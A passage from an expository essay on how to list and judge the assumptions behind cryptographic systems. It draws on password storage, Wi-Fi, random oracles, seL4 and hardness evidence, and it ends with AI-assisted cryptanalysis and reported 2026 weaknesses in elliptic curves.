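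It helps to classify assumptions by whether their truth depends on the application. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, call those that don't separable. A hash function is as hard to reverse in a voting system as in a login system, but whether passwords are unpredictable depends on who picks them. They also draw attention to numerical parameters, which are easy to overlook. American export rules once forced products to use short keys, and the National Security Agency almost certainly chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard random-number generator, so that it could predict the output. In both cases, the general hardness assumptions could be true even though the particular numbers made the systems weak. The list of assumptions should therefore include each number, who chose it and how.

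### The password system in full

The table applies the procedure to a login system that stores salted hashes.

| Part | Assumption | Kind | What would show it false | Change that removes or weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | No feasible program finds an input matching a stored value with less work than guessing passwords | Mathematical | A faster attack | Restrict access to the file too, so that a thief needs both failures |
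| Salt | No two users have the same salt | Empirical | Two equal salts in the file | Use 128 random bits per user and reject repeats |
| Password entropy | Each password is a random choice among at least 2<sup>80</sup> strings | Modelling | A password that appears in a dictionary attack, or a generator with few starting values | Issue passwords from a tested generator, or replace them with a key stored on a device |
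| Guesses | No attacker makes more than 2<sup>60</sup> guesses | Empirical | Affordable hardware that can make more | Use a deliberately slow hash function |
| Memory | Only the login program holds the typed password, and it erases the password after hashing | Modelling | The password in a log, crash report or copy of memory | Never send the server a password |
| Code | The program accepts an input exactly when the hash of the salt and the whole input equals the stored value | Modelling | One accepted input with a different hash | Prove the program correct, or make it shorter |
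| Hardware | The processor follows its manual, and memory changes only when a program writes to it | Empirical | A bit that changes without a write | Use memory that detects and corrects errors |
| Users | Users type the password only into this system and use it nowhere else | Empirical | The same password in another site's leak | Use a device that answers only the genuine site |

The table's assumption about the hash is stronger than the usual definition of a one-way function, which concerns random strings of a given length. There are 2<sup>256</sup> strings of 256 bits, but the table allows for as few as 2<sup>80</sup> passwords, so a function could be hard to reverse on nearly all strings and still be easy to reverse on every password.

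Salts have to differ between users, so they must be long enough. Early Unix used 12-bit salts, so only 4,096 were possible. In a file with six million users, like LinkedIn's, about 1,460 users would share each salt, and a thief could test a guess against all of them with one hash. The salt does not have to be secret, and a designer who lists secrecy as an assumption will waste effort protecting it.

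The list of assumptions needs a separate entry for memory, as a bug at Twitter shows. In May 2018, the company advised all its users to consider changing their passwords. It stored passwords as hashes made with bcrypt, a standard slow hash function, but the bug had written the typed passwords to an internal log before the hashing finished. Anyone with access to the log could read them without reversing bcrypt.

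The code can also fail even when the hash function works as designed. In October 2024, Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, found that one of its programs used bcrypt to hash a user's identifier, username and password as a single string. Since bcrypt ignores everything after the 72nd byte, a username of 52 characters or more could leave no room for the password. Under some conditions, a person could then log in with the username alone. Cryptographers also make such errors in the code they publish with their own designs. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of how well five AI models could break cryptographic schemes, about 22% of each model's practical breaks exploited the reference implementation, and the rest exploited the design.

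Even the assumption that hardware works correctly can fail. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. In *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses*, Daniel Gruss and colleagues (2018) used it to alter the Linux program that checks a user's password before running a command as administrator. They disabled the check by changing the program's copy in memory, while the copy on disk remained correct.

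### Designing assumptions out

In MIRI's dialogue, the philanthropist plans to hide one key, and the professional brings up hiding seven to show what that approach would lead to. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of finding each key. If those chances were independent, the attacker would have a one-in-ten-million chance of finding all seven. But a single flaw that lets the attacker read the whole disk exposes every key on it. If the chance of such a flaw is one in fifty, the risk stays at least that high however many keys the disk holds. Adding code to hide more keys also creates more places where such a flaw could occur.

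Even with extra keys, the server still has to decrypt the password at every login, so an attacker can try to trick it into doing so. A server that stores only hashes can't be tricked this way because it has no procedure for recovering a password. The dialogue draws the general lesson that any part of a system can fail unless the design removes it.

The method also works when nobody has thought of an attack. Companies used to send email from the invented address donotreply@donotreply.com, assuming that replies went nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, some of which included bank statements. Using an address the company controlled would have been simpler than estimating how likely this was.

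The password system shows why Yudkowsky prefers two true assumptions to one false one. It assumes that users pick unpredictable passwords, but the passwords that Morris and Thompson collected show that this is mostly false. A designer can remove this assumption by giving each user a device that holds a private signing key. At login the server sends a random number, called a challenge, and the device signs it. The server needs only the matching public key, which is not secret. This removes the entries for password entropy, memory, and reuse on other systems. The designer must instead assume that nobody can forge the signatures, that the server does not repeat a challenge, and that the device keeps its key secret. The list is hardly any shorter, but each new entry has a reasonable chance of being true.

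In *Trust a Few*, Mittal and Thakkar (2026) give a method for working out which assumptions a protocol needs, using a signed challenge as their example. They start with three candidates: the user's key is secret, the server's signing key is secret, and the challenge is fresh. They then look for attacks that are possible when none of these holds, and list the assumptions that would rule out each one. An attacker who has the user's key can forge an answer, and only the secrecy of that key prevents this. An attacker who has recorded an old answer can replay it if the server repeats a challenge, and only freshness prevents this. A set of assumptions is sufficient if, for each attack, it includes at least one assumption that rules it out. The system therefore needs the user's key to be secret and the challenge to be fresh, but it does not need the server's key to be secret.

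In a variant, the user's device answers the challenge by encrypting it twice, under two different keys. Forging an answer requires both keys, so it is enough for either one to be secret. This protection is worth having only when a single event is unlikely to expose all the keys. The same condition applies to seven hidden keys, which might seem to give this kind of protection.

Mittal and Thakkar applied the method to ten protocols and their variants. One was a model of the public-key extension of Kerberos, a widely used login protocol, with the fix its designers adopted after researchers found a flaw in 2005. The published security claim included an assumption that the client does not need in order to authenticate the server. The method also reports any attack that no candidate assumption would stop, so the designer can see that the list is incomplete. But it can only report attacks that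 the model can represent.

### Failures with the hardness assumption intact

In 1979, Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman described how two people could play poker over a communication line without a trusted dealer. Each card is a number x. A player chooses a secret odd number a and locks the card by computing x<sup>a</sup> mod q, the remainder after dividing x<sup>a</sup> by a large prime q. Recovering a is a discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knew how to solve for large q.

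Lipton (2010), in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, recalls spotting a leak as soon as the paper arrived. Some numbers are squares modulo q, and it is easy to test which. For q = 11, the squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Locking the card 3 with the exponent 7 gives 9, which is also a square, and locking the card 2 gives 7, which, like 2, is not. Locking with any odd exponent preserves this property, so a locked card reveals one bit about the original card. Lipton showed that the dealer could use this to control who got the aces. Rivest replied by return of post with a fix that stopped the dealer, but the other player could still learn a few bits about the dealer's hand, which is enough to win in the long run.

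Neither attack recovered the secret exponent. The missing assumption was that a locked card reveals nothing about which card it is, which is much stronger than assuming that nobody can unlock it. Goldwasser and Micali later told Lipton that the attack had influenced their definition of secure encryption, which also rules out partial leaks.

WPA2, the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks used in 2017, failed even though its main parts had security proofs. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues proved that its handshake, in which a laptop and an access point agree on a key, keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. Jakob Jonsson had already proved that the encryption mode WPA2 uses for data is secure if the sender never reuses a packet number with the same key.

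In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to make a laptop break that condition. When the laptop receives message 3 of the handshake, it installs the key, resets its packet counter and replies with message 4. If message 4 is lost, the access point resends message 3, and the laptop reinstalls the same key and resets the counter again. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking message 4. The laptop then encrypts new packets with packet numbers it has already used, which is like using a one-time pad twice.

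The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem is still true. Its proof did not model the installation of the key, and so did not address how often it happens. Jonsson's proof stated the condition on packet numbers, but nobody had proved that the rest of the protocol met it. Some Linux and Android devices were even more vulnerable because they followed a suggestion in the Wi-Fi standard to erase the key from memory after installing it. When message 3 arrived again, they installed a key made entirely of zeros. Erasing secrets is usually good practice, and the table above includes it, but here it was safe only if the software never installed the key twice.

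A designer can also list a hardness assumption that has little to do with the attacks that matter. *Beyond Explicit Generators* (2026) recalls Shpilrain and Ushakov's observation that, for some key-exchange protocols based on group theory, solving the problem assumed to be hard is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack. A proposal to build encryption from operads, which are algebraic systems for combining operations, had this weakness. Its designers related security to the difficulty of recovering a secret operation from its effect on public data. *Cryptanalysis of operad-based cryptography* (2026) breaks the key agreement by looking for any suitable operation that reproduces the public data. In one case that the designers considered promising, a formula gives such an operation. The paper concludes that "it is not enough that recovering a secret is hard". The proof for the login system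 avoids this mistake by requiring every preimage to be hard to find, including those that are not Alice's password.

Bartosz Naskrecki's study of August 2026 suggests that such errors are common enough to search for systematically. It covers eight published constructions that failed because they used their supporting assumption wrongly, though the assumption itself could still be true. Olejnik's *AI grinding* describes three failures of the same kind, some from joint work with Naskrecki. The method was to have AI models propose many attacks and to trust only those that passed a check.

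One of Olejnik's cases was a scheme for computing on encrypted data. Its security was supposed to follow from Ring-LWE, the assumption that certain systems of equations are infeasible to solve when they contain small random errors. But the scheme encodes the errors in a way that makes them disappear for a family of error distributions that its conditions allow. Without the errors, the equations are easy to solve, and an attacker can usually compute the secret key from the public key. A journal published the scheme in August, and Olejnik found the flaw on the first day of examining it.

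Another case was an electronic voting protocol meant to protect voters from coercion by letting them produce fake receipts. The fakes differ statistically from real receipts at every permitted setting, so a coercer can tell them apart. The last was a commitment scheme, a digital sealed envelope, in which the person opening it supplies a multiplier. The rules allow the multiplier to be zero, which turns the equation that the recipient checks into 0 = 0, so that person can open the same envelope to reveal any message. Anyone could have tested the assumption that the multiplier is not zero in a minute if somebody had written it down. HAWK, a signature scheme that its team withdrew from standardisation in 2026, is a less clear-cut example. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), the cryptographer Léo Ducas said that the attack on it exposed a weakness in HAWK's specific design rather than in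 the underlying mathematics.

The list should also include the assumption that the proof is correct. In a blog post, Lipton discusses a 2007 protocol whose authors had supported their hardness assumption with a proof in an idealised model, where attackers may use only a few basic operations. Other researchers broke the protocol two years later, and Lipton blamed the model for excluding real attackers. One of the protocol's authors replied below the post that the proof had a bug and that the attack worked inside the model as well. Checking proofs by computer has made this assumption easier to justify.

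### An assumption everyone knows to be false

Many proofs treat the hash function as a random oracle, although no real hash function is one. A table of random answers to every 256-bit input would have 2<sup>256</sup> entries, while SHA-256 is a short public program that anyone can run, study or put inside another program. Judson and Feigenbaum call the random oracle a heuristic model that researchers adopt because the mathematics would otherwise be too difficult. They describe its acceptance as a social process, since no proof can show that such a model is good enough.

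Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, constructed a signature scheme that is provably secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. In simplified form, the construction adds a rule to a secure scheme. Before signing a message m, the signer runs m as a program, with its own text as the input, and publishes the private key if the output equals the hash H(m).

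If H is a random oracle, the rule does no harm. The program's output depends only on m, while H(m) is an independent random string of, say, 256 bits, so each message an attacker tries has one chance in 2<sup>256</sup> of triggering the rule. If H is SHA-256, the attacker asks for a signature on the text of a program that computes SHA-256. Running the program on its own text gives H(m), so the signer publishes the key. Switching to a different hash function doesn't help, because the attacker can submit a program for that one instead. The published construction is more complicated because it must also handle hash functions that run longer than any time limit the signer sets in advance.

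The usual defence is that no sensible person would build a signer like this. Koblitz and Menezes, despite their doubts about security proofs in general, found it reassuring that leading theorists who set out to discredit the random oracle could produce only contrived failures. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what their result meant and ended the paper with three separate conclusions. Goldreich thought designers should reject a scheme that fails with a random oracle but not trust one merely because it succeeds.

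A 2025 attack on proofs that use the Fiat–Shamir method weakened the defence considerably. Suppose a company runs a long program and wants to convince a customer that the output is right without making the customer rerun it. In an interactive proof, the customer asks random questions about the computation, and the company must commit to each answer before it sees the next question. A lying company will almost certainly be caught, because it cannot predict the questions. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the need for a live customer by having the company compute each question itself, as a hash of everything it has sent so far. If the hash function were a random oracle, the company still could not plan for the questions.

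Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a standard proof system of this kind that people use in practice. They built a program that computes the hash function as it runs, so it can predict the question the method will generate and arrange its values to pass the resulting check, even though the claimed output is false. The attack can be adapted to any hash function. They also showed that for any program and any output the attacker wants, there is a second program that behaves identically to the original and has an acceptable proof of that output, even if the output is wrong. Testing a program's behavior is therefore not enough to tell whether proofs about it can be trusted.

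Like the 1998 counterexample, the attack works by getting the scheme to run the hash function's code. A signer has no reason to run its messages as programs, but this proof system is designed to certify programs, which other people may supply. The attacker needs some control over how the program is written, so the result does not endanger every use of Fiat–Shamir, and the attack has not broken ordinary signatures based on it. One possible repair is to use a hash function that takes more sequential steps than the system allows in the programs it certifies.

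A designer who relies on a random oracle should therefore also write down a narrower assumption, such as "Nobody can make this system run a program that computes SHA-256 on its own transcript." SHA-256 is not a random oracle, so security can't depend on its being one, but an engineer can investigate whether the narrower assumption holds for a particular system. Checking it would have revealed both of these attacks, though it may miss others. A login server that only hashes passwords and compares the results easily satisfies the assumption.

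### seL4's published assumptions

In 1976, Gerald Popek told a summer study group about a project to prove that the kernel of an operating system was secure. The kernel is the core program that controls memory and decides what other programs may do. Popek wrote a formula on the blackboard that was supposed to mean the kernel leaked no data, and expected the proof to take two years. Lipton, who was in the audience, proved it immediately. The formula was a theorem of set theory that held for every function, so it was true of every kernel, including one that leaked everything. Asking what kind of kernel would make the formula false would have exposed the problem.

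Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the seL4 kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what a formal specification allows, for every input and every sequence of requests. The computer-checked proof rules out many common causes of security holes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and the work uncovered 144 defects in code that people had already tested and used. The team later proved that, in a correctly configured system, the specification prevents programs from changing or reading data without permission (integrity and confidentiality). These theorems would be false if the specification allowed such access, so they are a useful check on whether it describes what people want.

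The team also publishes what the proofs leave out. Its main assumptions are these:

- The compiler translates the C code correctly.
- The few hundred lines written directly in assembly language are correct.
- The code that starts the kernel sets it up as the proof expects.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- The hardware behaves correctly, and devices that can write to memory by themselves do not overwrite the kernel.
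- For confidentiality, no program learns secrets by measuring how long operations take.

Some of these assumptions still use the word "correctly", which Yudkowsky's rule would forbid, but the team has replaced one of them with a more precise one. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein proved that the compiled machine code for one type of ARM processor matches the C code. Users of that version no longer have to trust the compiler. They instead have to assume that the processor behaves like a particular formal model of ARM instructions, which engineers can test by running instructions on a real chip and comparing the results with the model's.

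The entry on timing became important in January 2018, when researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that use timing to read memory the processor should have protected. Neither contradicted the confidentiality theorem, which did not cover timing. Users of seL4 who had read the list could see that they needed another defence. In 2019, *Time Protection*, by Qian Ge and colleagues, proposed one that would make the kernel responsible for preventing timing leaks, just as it already protects memory.

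## Judging whether a hardness assumption is reasonable

A hardness assumption is a claim about every possible algorithm, so no experiment can confirm it, whereas engineers can test seL4's processor model on a real chip. Cryptographers judge the assumption by its form, its relation to other problems, and how hard people have tried to refute it.

Hardness assumptions differ a lot in how reasonable they are. Two well-known ones are that nobody can feasibly reverse SHA-256 and that nobody can feasibly factor the product of two large random primes. A more doubtful one comes from an imaginary conversation in Moni Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003). Alice tells Bob that she has designed a scheme with very short signatures. To sign a message, she hashes it with a new hash function, then applies the inverse of another new function, which only she can compute. Bob asks what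 assumption the scheme relies on. Alice replies that it must be hard to sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. Bob has no reason to trust the new functions, but he is more bothered that Alice seems simply to have assumed that her scheme is secure.

### How someone could show it to be false

Naor grades assumptions by how easily someone could show that they were false. An organiser publishes a challenge that anyone who can break the assumption can solve, and others check the solution.

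Designing such a challenge is hard because a precise assumption includes a probability. Suppose the assumption is that no feasible program can factor more than one in a million of the products. A program that factored two in a million would refute this, but it would almost certainly fail on any single number the organiser published. Naor's solution is to publish a short description of a hash function and one target value, and to accept the factors of any product that hashes to the target. The organiser chooses the length of the hash so that millions of products qualify, and the program can probably factor some of them. The challenge still fits on a page, and checking an answer means multiplying two numbers, hashing the result and testing that both numbers are prime. Naor calls an assumption efficiently falsifiable if it has a challenge this easy to create and check.

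The assumption that SHA-256 is hard to reverse gets the next grade down, plain "falsifiable". In the factoring challenge, nobody has to filter out unsuitable numbers, because they have no valid solution. For one-way functions in general, Naor knew no way to identify possible outputs except by computing them from inputs. The organiser therefore has to hash many random inputs and publish the list of results, and the solver must reverse one entry. If the assumption allows attackers a success rate of one in a trillion, the list needs about a trillion entries, which for SHA-256 would take up 32 terabytes.

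A list may not be enough for Alice's scheme, because if attackers can choose which messages they see signed, the organiser can't print the signatures in advance. The obvious remedy is to run the attacker's program and sign each message when the program requests it, but then checking the attack takes at least as long as the attack itself. Naor calls assumptions of this kind "somewhat falsifiable".

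Some assumptions get no grade. In Naor's example, an attacker receives two numbers, g and h, and must produce g<sup>z</sup> and h<sup>z</sup> for some exponent z. The assumption is that for any program that does this, another feasible program can produce the same pair along with z. To refute it, someone would have to produce such pairs and show that no feasible program could extract z, which would itself be an unproved claim about hardness.

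The grade measures how easy it would be to tell that an assumption is false, not how likely it is to be false. For example, the assumption that nobody can factor a ten-digit number is easy to refute, and it is false. But the grade does affect how strongly the lack of a known attack supports an assumption. An unclaimed prize for a clear public challenge is stronger evidence for the assumption behind it than the lack of a refutation is for a claim about what programs know.

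### A goal that falsifiable assumptions cannot reach

A designer might decide to use only falsifiable assumptions. In 2011, Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs proved that this rule limits which security proofs are possible. They studied short proofs of long claims. A company might send such a proof to convince a customer that it did a large computation properly. The proof is a single message of perhaps a few hundred bytes, however much evidence supports the claim.

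Their argument compares two senders and uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no feasible program can tell from a random one. An honest sender picks a seed, computes the string, and uses the seed to write a short proof that the string came from the generator. A cheat picks a truly random string, which almost certainly did not come from the generator, and spends unlimited time looking for a short proof that the customer will accept. If the scheme works for honest senders, the cheat can choose strings and proofs that no feasible program can tell from honest ones. If the cheat couldn't do this, someone could tell generated strings from random ones by trying every possible short proof, but a strong enough generator rules that out.

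Suppose a reduction can use any successful cheat to win the public challenge for some falsifiable assumption. We can give it the honest sender's messages instead of the cheat's. The reduction and the organiser are both feasible programs, so neither can distinguish the two sets of messages, and the reduction still wins. The honest sender does not need unlimited time, so the reduction and the sender together form a feasible program that wins the challenge, which means the assumption is false.

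The theorem covers reductions that run the attacker's program without studying its code, as the login system's reduction does, and it assumes that strong generators exist. Designers of short proofs have therefore relied on random oracles or on assumptions about what information can be extracted from a program. Researchers have since built short proofs from a standard lattice assumption for a narrower class of claims, those about the results of ordinary step-by-step computations. For the general case, a designer has to find an unusual kind of reduction that the theorem doesn't cover, accept an assumption that is hard to refute, or do without a security proof.

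### Whether the assumption is independent of the scheme

Alice's assumption is refutable, at least in Naor's weakest sense, but a proof based on it would add nothing. Goldwasser and Kalai built on Naor's work in 2015 because they saw a growing number of assumptions that were hard to separate from the schemes using them. They wanted assumptions to be independent of the schemes, so a practical question is whether anybody who had never heard of the scheme would study the problem.

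The assumption that factoring is hard is clearly independent of the encryption schemes that use it, since mathematicians worked on factoring long before anyone used it for encryption. The assumption that SHA-256 is one-way is only partly independent. It isn't tied to any particular login system, but it amounts to assuming that SHA-256 works as intended, and nobody has derived it from the hardness of a simpler problem. It is still more credible than Alice's assumption because a huge number of systems rely on it. One attack would affect all of them, so many people have a reason to look for one.

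Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, complained that newcomers expect security proofs to rest on a few natural, well-studied problems and instead meet "a menagerie of ornate and bizarre mathematical problems". The added features of these problems can help the attacker. In 2004, for example, Dan Boneh and Xavier Boyen proved a signature scheme secure under the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption, which says that an attacker given g, g<sup>x</sup>, g<sup>x²</sup> and so on, up to some limit, cannot feasibly find a number c together with g<sup>1/(x+c)</sup>. The reduction needs the extra powers to answer the attacker's requests for signatures.

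Two years later, Jung Hee Cheon showed that the extra powers can also reveal x. In a group with p elements, a general method for finding x from g<sup>x</sup> alone takes about √p steps. An attacker who also has g to the power x<sup>d</sup>, where d divides p − 1, needs only about √(p/d) + √d. With p near 2<sup>160</sup> and d near 2<sup>40</sup>, the number of steps falls from about 2<sup>80</sup> to about 2<sup>60</sup>. Designers can compensate by using a larger group, but a reader who mistook the assumption for the ordinary discrete logarithm problem would have chosen one that was too small.

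Oded Goldreich had already answered an earlier article by Koblitz and Menezes in a 2006 essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, and accused them of misunderstanding theoretical work in the field. Goldreich's later essay *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, written around a panel discussion in December 2013, is more useful here because it suggests how to handle the growing number of assumptions. Goldreich points out that complexity theorists would never present a result that depends on P ≠ NP without saying so, and asks cryptographers to state their assumptions too, by writing "We have primitive P, assuming A" and never just "We have primitive P".

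Labelling results with the assumptions they depend on was useful in 2026. When the Unique Games Conjecture, one of Goldreich's examples, was proved, every result labelled as depending on it became a theorem too. Readers could also find the results that lost their support when the Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to be false.

Labelling an assumption doesn't fully address Koblitz and Menezes's criticism, though. The critics are right that a label such as "assuming strong Diffie–Hellman" helps a reader only if somebody has studied that problem, and it may be that nobody has. Heninger (2024), in *On Incentives and Cryptanalysis*, reports that designers were producing new lattice assumptions faster than anyone could analyse them. Some were variations on standard assumptions that made weaknesses harder to see.

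### Tests that can turn into rules

Cormac Herley's slides, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, give a reason not to turn these tests into requirements, such as a rule that a reasonable assumption must be independent of the scheme. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that no observation can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. Refuting it would require finding a system that is secure without the measure, and nobody can observe that a system will resist every future attack. A single break, however, can refute a claim that a measure is sufficient.

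This means security advice keeps growing, because new attacks add measures and nothing ever removes them. Herley's example is the advice to use a strong, different password for every account. For 100 accounts with 40-bit passwords, a user would have to remember 4,000 random bits, plus another 524 to know which password goes where, which is like memorising 1,361 digits of pi.

A hardness assumption is falsifiable, which Herley asks of security claims, since one working attack would refute it. If people treat the tests for judging assumptions as requirements, they are making a claim that can't be refuted, because nobody can point to an assumption that fails a test and is certainly true. Herley recommends replacing such claims with predictions about outcomes under stated conditions. For the independence test, the prediction could be that assumptions invented for one scheme fail more often within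 ten years than assumptions that many schemes share. Researchers could check this by counting the failures. Until they do, failing a test is a reason to have less confidence in an assumption, but not to reject it automatically.

### Typical cases and worst cases

A system needs a problem that is hard for nearly every key, so it helps to have a proof that a few easy cases would make all cases easy. Such a proof exists for discrete logarithms. Suppose a program can find the exponent for 1% of the powers of g in some group, and we want to find x from g<sup>x</sup>. We pick a random r and multiply g<sup>x</sup> by g<sup>r</sup>, which gives g<sup>x+r</sup>. This is equally likely to be any power in the group, so the program has a 1% chance of finding x + r, and we can then subtract r to get x. After 500 random choices of r, the chance that we still haven't found x is below 1%. So within any one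 group, the problem can't be easy for 1% of powers and hard for the rest.

No similar method is known for factoring. A program that factors 1% of products might not help with the other 99%, so someone who generates keys has to assume that products that are easy to factor are rare or avoidable.

Miklós Ajtai proved a stronger result for lattices in 1996. A program that solved random instances of a certain lattice problem could also approximately solve a related problem on every lattice, including the hardest ones. Several encryption schemes use later versions of this result. It rules out the random instances being unusually easy, which is a danger when designers make up their own distribution of keys. But we still have to assume that the related problem is hard on at least some lattices. P ≠ NP probably doesn't imply this, because the approximation is so loose that the related problem is unlikely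 to be NP-hard. The reductions also lose so much efficiency that they offer little support for the key sizes people use.

SHA-256 has no such reduction, but its design also gives attackers less to work with. The reduction for discrete logarithms works because multiplying powers adds their exponents, and attackers can use that regularity too. The designers of SHA-256 mixed simple operations to leave as little regularity as possible, even though this gave up the chance of a similar proof.

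### Evidence from the problem itself

Barak's 2017 survey compares the evidence for private-key and public-key cryptography. The evidence that one-way functions exist is mostly the large number of candidates, including hash functions, ciphers and puzzles such as the planted clique. Combining many simple operations usually produces a function that is hard to reverse, unless the operations share some special property such as linearity.

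This is better evidence for one-way functions in general than for SHA-256. Designers of practical functions want speed, so they use as few rounds of scrambling as they think safe. Barak notes that designing secure functions would be much easier if users accepted ones 100 times slower, such as a cipher with 1,000 rounds instead of 10. However, cryptographers call a function weak as soon as someone finds any attack faster than guessing, and many "broken" functions are still exponentially hard to reverse.

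Barak found no strong evidence that factoring is hard. The problem has a lot of mathematical structure that nobody fully understands, and the best known algorithms are already far faster than trying every divisor. Peter Shor's algorithm would solve it in polynomial time on a large quantum computer. Barak imagines a mathematician finding a fast way to factor and compute discrete logarithms in December 1977, just after RSA became public. Researchers would probably have concluded that public-key encryption was impossible and distrusted every later proposal. No known mathematics rules out such an algorithm, so some of our trust in public-key encryption may come from the order in which people discovered things.

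Designers would also have few alternatives if factoring turned out to be easy. According to Barak, nearly all public-key systems belong to two families, one based on factoring and discrete logarithms and the other on lattices and error-correcting codes. If either family were broken, designers would have essentially only the other, whereas they could replace a broken hash function with one of many others.

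Comparing a problem with related problems can also provide evidence of how hard it is. Wouter Castryck, one of the researchers Heninger interviewed, trusted discrete logarithms on elliptic curves less than factoring whole numbers. Many problems about whole numbers have a counterpart about polynomials that is often easier. Factoring polynomials, for example, is easy. The elliptic-curve problem belongs on the polynomial side, where Castryck expected attackers to have more tools.

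In 2013, Bernstein and Lange wrote in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* that cryptanalysis of AES-128, RSA-3072 and the standard curve P-256 seemed to have stabilised enough to support the usual estimates of their strength. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the US government's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably much weaker than people thought, and notes that the advice does not single out RSA. If this inference is right, Castryck's suspicion was a better guide than the record of failed attacks.

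### Who tried, and what they stood to gain

The main evidence for most hardness assumptions is that people have attacked them for years and failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people tried, what they tried, and whether a successful attack would have become public.

Heninger asked a small group of researchers about research on factoring, in what she calls "totally unscientific" interviews. Public research on factoring received at most a few hundred thousand dollars a year, compared with roughly a billion for quantum computing. Industry was not interested. Heninger considered factoring a bad topic for graduate students, who would need deep number theory and serious programming skills, with no clear reward. Someone who works on it for three years without finding a faster method has little to publish.

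The theoretical running time of the best general factoring algorithm had not improved between the early 1990s and Heninger's talk in 2024. This could mean that no better algorithm exists or that few people were looking for one. Emmanuel Thomé and Antoine Joux, who are among the people best placed to judge because they have worked on algorithms for these problems, believed that the true difficulty is quasi-polynomial, only a little above polynomial. They therefore expected the hardness assumption to be false for large enough numbers. Thomé also thought that, with more investment, researchers could have made a major 2013 advance on a related problem five to ten years earlier. Record-breaking factorisations are weak evidence about whether a better algorithm exists, because most of the effort goes into running a known algorithm on more computers.

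Hash functions and ciphers have received more useful scrutiny. The same people tend to design and attack them, and they can publish partial results, such as attacks on versions with fewer rounds. In 2012, for example, Dmitry Khovratovich, Christian Rechberger and Alexandra Savelieva published a preimage attack on 45 of SHA-256's 64 steps. It took about 2<sup>255.5</sup> operations, only slightly fewer than the 2<sup>256</sup> needed for plain guessing. Results like this let outsiders see how far attackers have got, so they don't have to guess from a lack of published attacks. Alice's scheme has no such record, and perhaps nobody except its reviewers will ever attack it.

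In *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green tried to estimate how much effort researchers have put into attacking public-key assumptions. Green had AI models search about 16,000 papers, classify those that attacked such assumptions, and estimate effort from the share of each author's publications on a topic. Two people who each devote half their papers to lattices for a year count as one "research-allocation year". Green warns that this measure may greatly overstate the time people spent, since a researcher who publishes only about lattices may still spend most of the week teaching.

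By this measure, lattices have received about 1.7 times as much effort as elliptic curves, and between 1.3 and 2.6 times under other ways of counting. Lattices took the lead in 2019. Factoring and the older form of the discrete logarithm problem together have still received more than either. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Bruce Schneier was surprised by the government's advice to move quickly to post-quantum encryption, which mostly uses lattices, because the algorithms are relatively new. But age is a poor measure of scrutiny, since the elliptic-curve problem is older than the lattice problems and has probably received less.

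Green's project also compares each target with the largest instance anyone has publicly solved. The gap is a factor of about 2<sup>35</sup> for 2048-bit RSA and about 2<sup>69</sup> for P-256. P-256 looked much further out of reach, but it is the one experts now suspect. The gap applies only if attackers keep using known methods, so it provides no protection against a new one.

These figures cover only published work. Paul Kocher, another of Heninger's interviewees, said that in classified research attackers may get most of the money and glory. In 2015, Koblitz and Menezes wondered whether the National Security Agency had stopped recommending P-256 because it knew of an attack whose running time was about the cube root of the group's size, instead of the square root. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports speculation that the new attack has exactly this running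 time. That is only a rumour, but if it is true, the agency might have known of the attack for a decade without any sign of it in the public record.

The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI are also withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a news report that OpenAI told its researchers to stop using AI on problems that might break cryptography, including factoring. If the report is true, the lack of an announcement about factoring is weaker evidence that factoring is hard, because one of the groups most able to find an attack may have stopped looking.

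### What twenty years without a break are worth

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that when an assumption is new, we think there is a 30% chance that it has a weakness people could find. If there is one, researchers find it at a steady rate of 0.1 a year, which gives them just under a 10% chance each year. The chance that such a weakness would stay hidden for 20 years is e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 0.135. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a weakness exists, given that nobody has found one, is

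(0.3 × 0.135) / (0.3 × 0.135 + 0.7) ≈ 0.055.

Our doubt has fallen from 30% to 5.5%. The chance of a break in the following year is 0.055 times just under 10%, or about 0.5%.

If AI makes the search ten times faster, the chance of finding an existing weakness within a year rises to 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, about 63%. The chance of a break next year becomes 3.5%, nearly seven times as high as before, although the function has not changed. But if the assumption survives the year, our doubt falls to about 2%. One year of fast search is equivalent to ten at the old speed, so we learn of a break sooner if there is one and gain confidence sooner if there isn't. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) includes the claim that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. But testing strengthens only our confidence unless designers also repair the weaknesses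 it finds.

Only the 20 years come from a calendar. The other inputs are judgements, and the table shows what happens when they change.

| Inputs | Doubt after 20 years | Chance of a public break next year, with search ten times faster | Doubt if no break appears |
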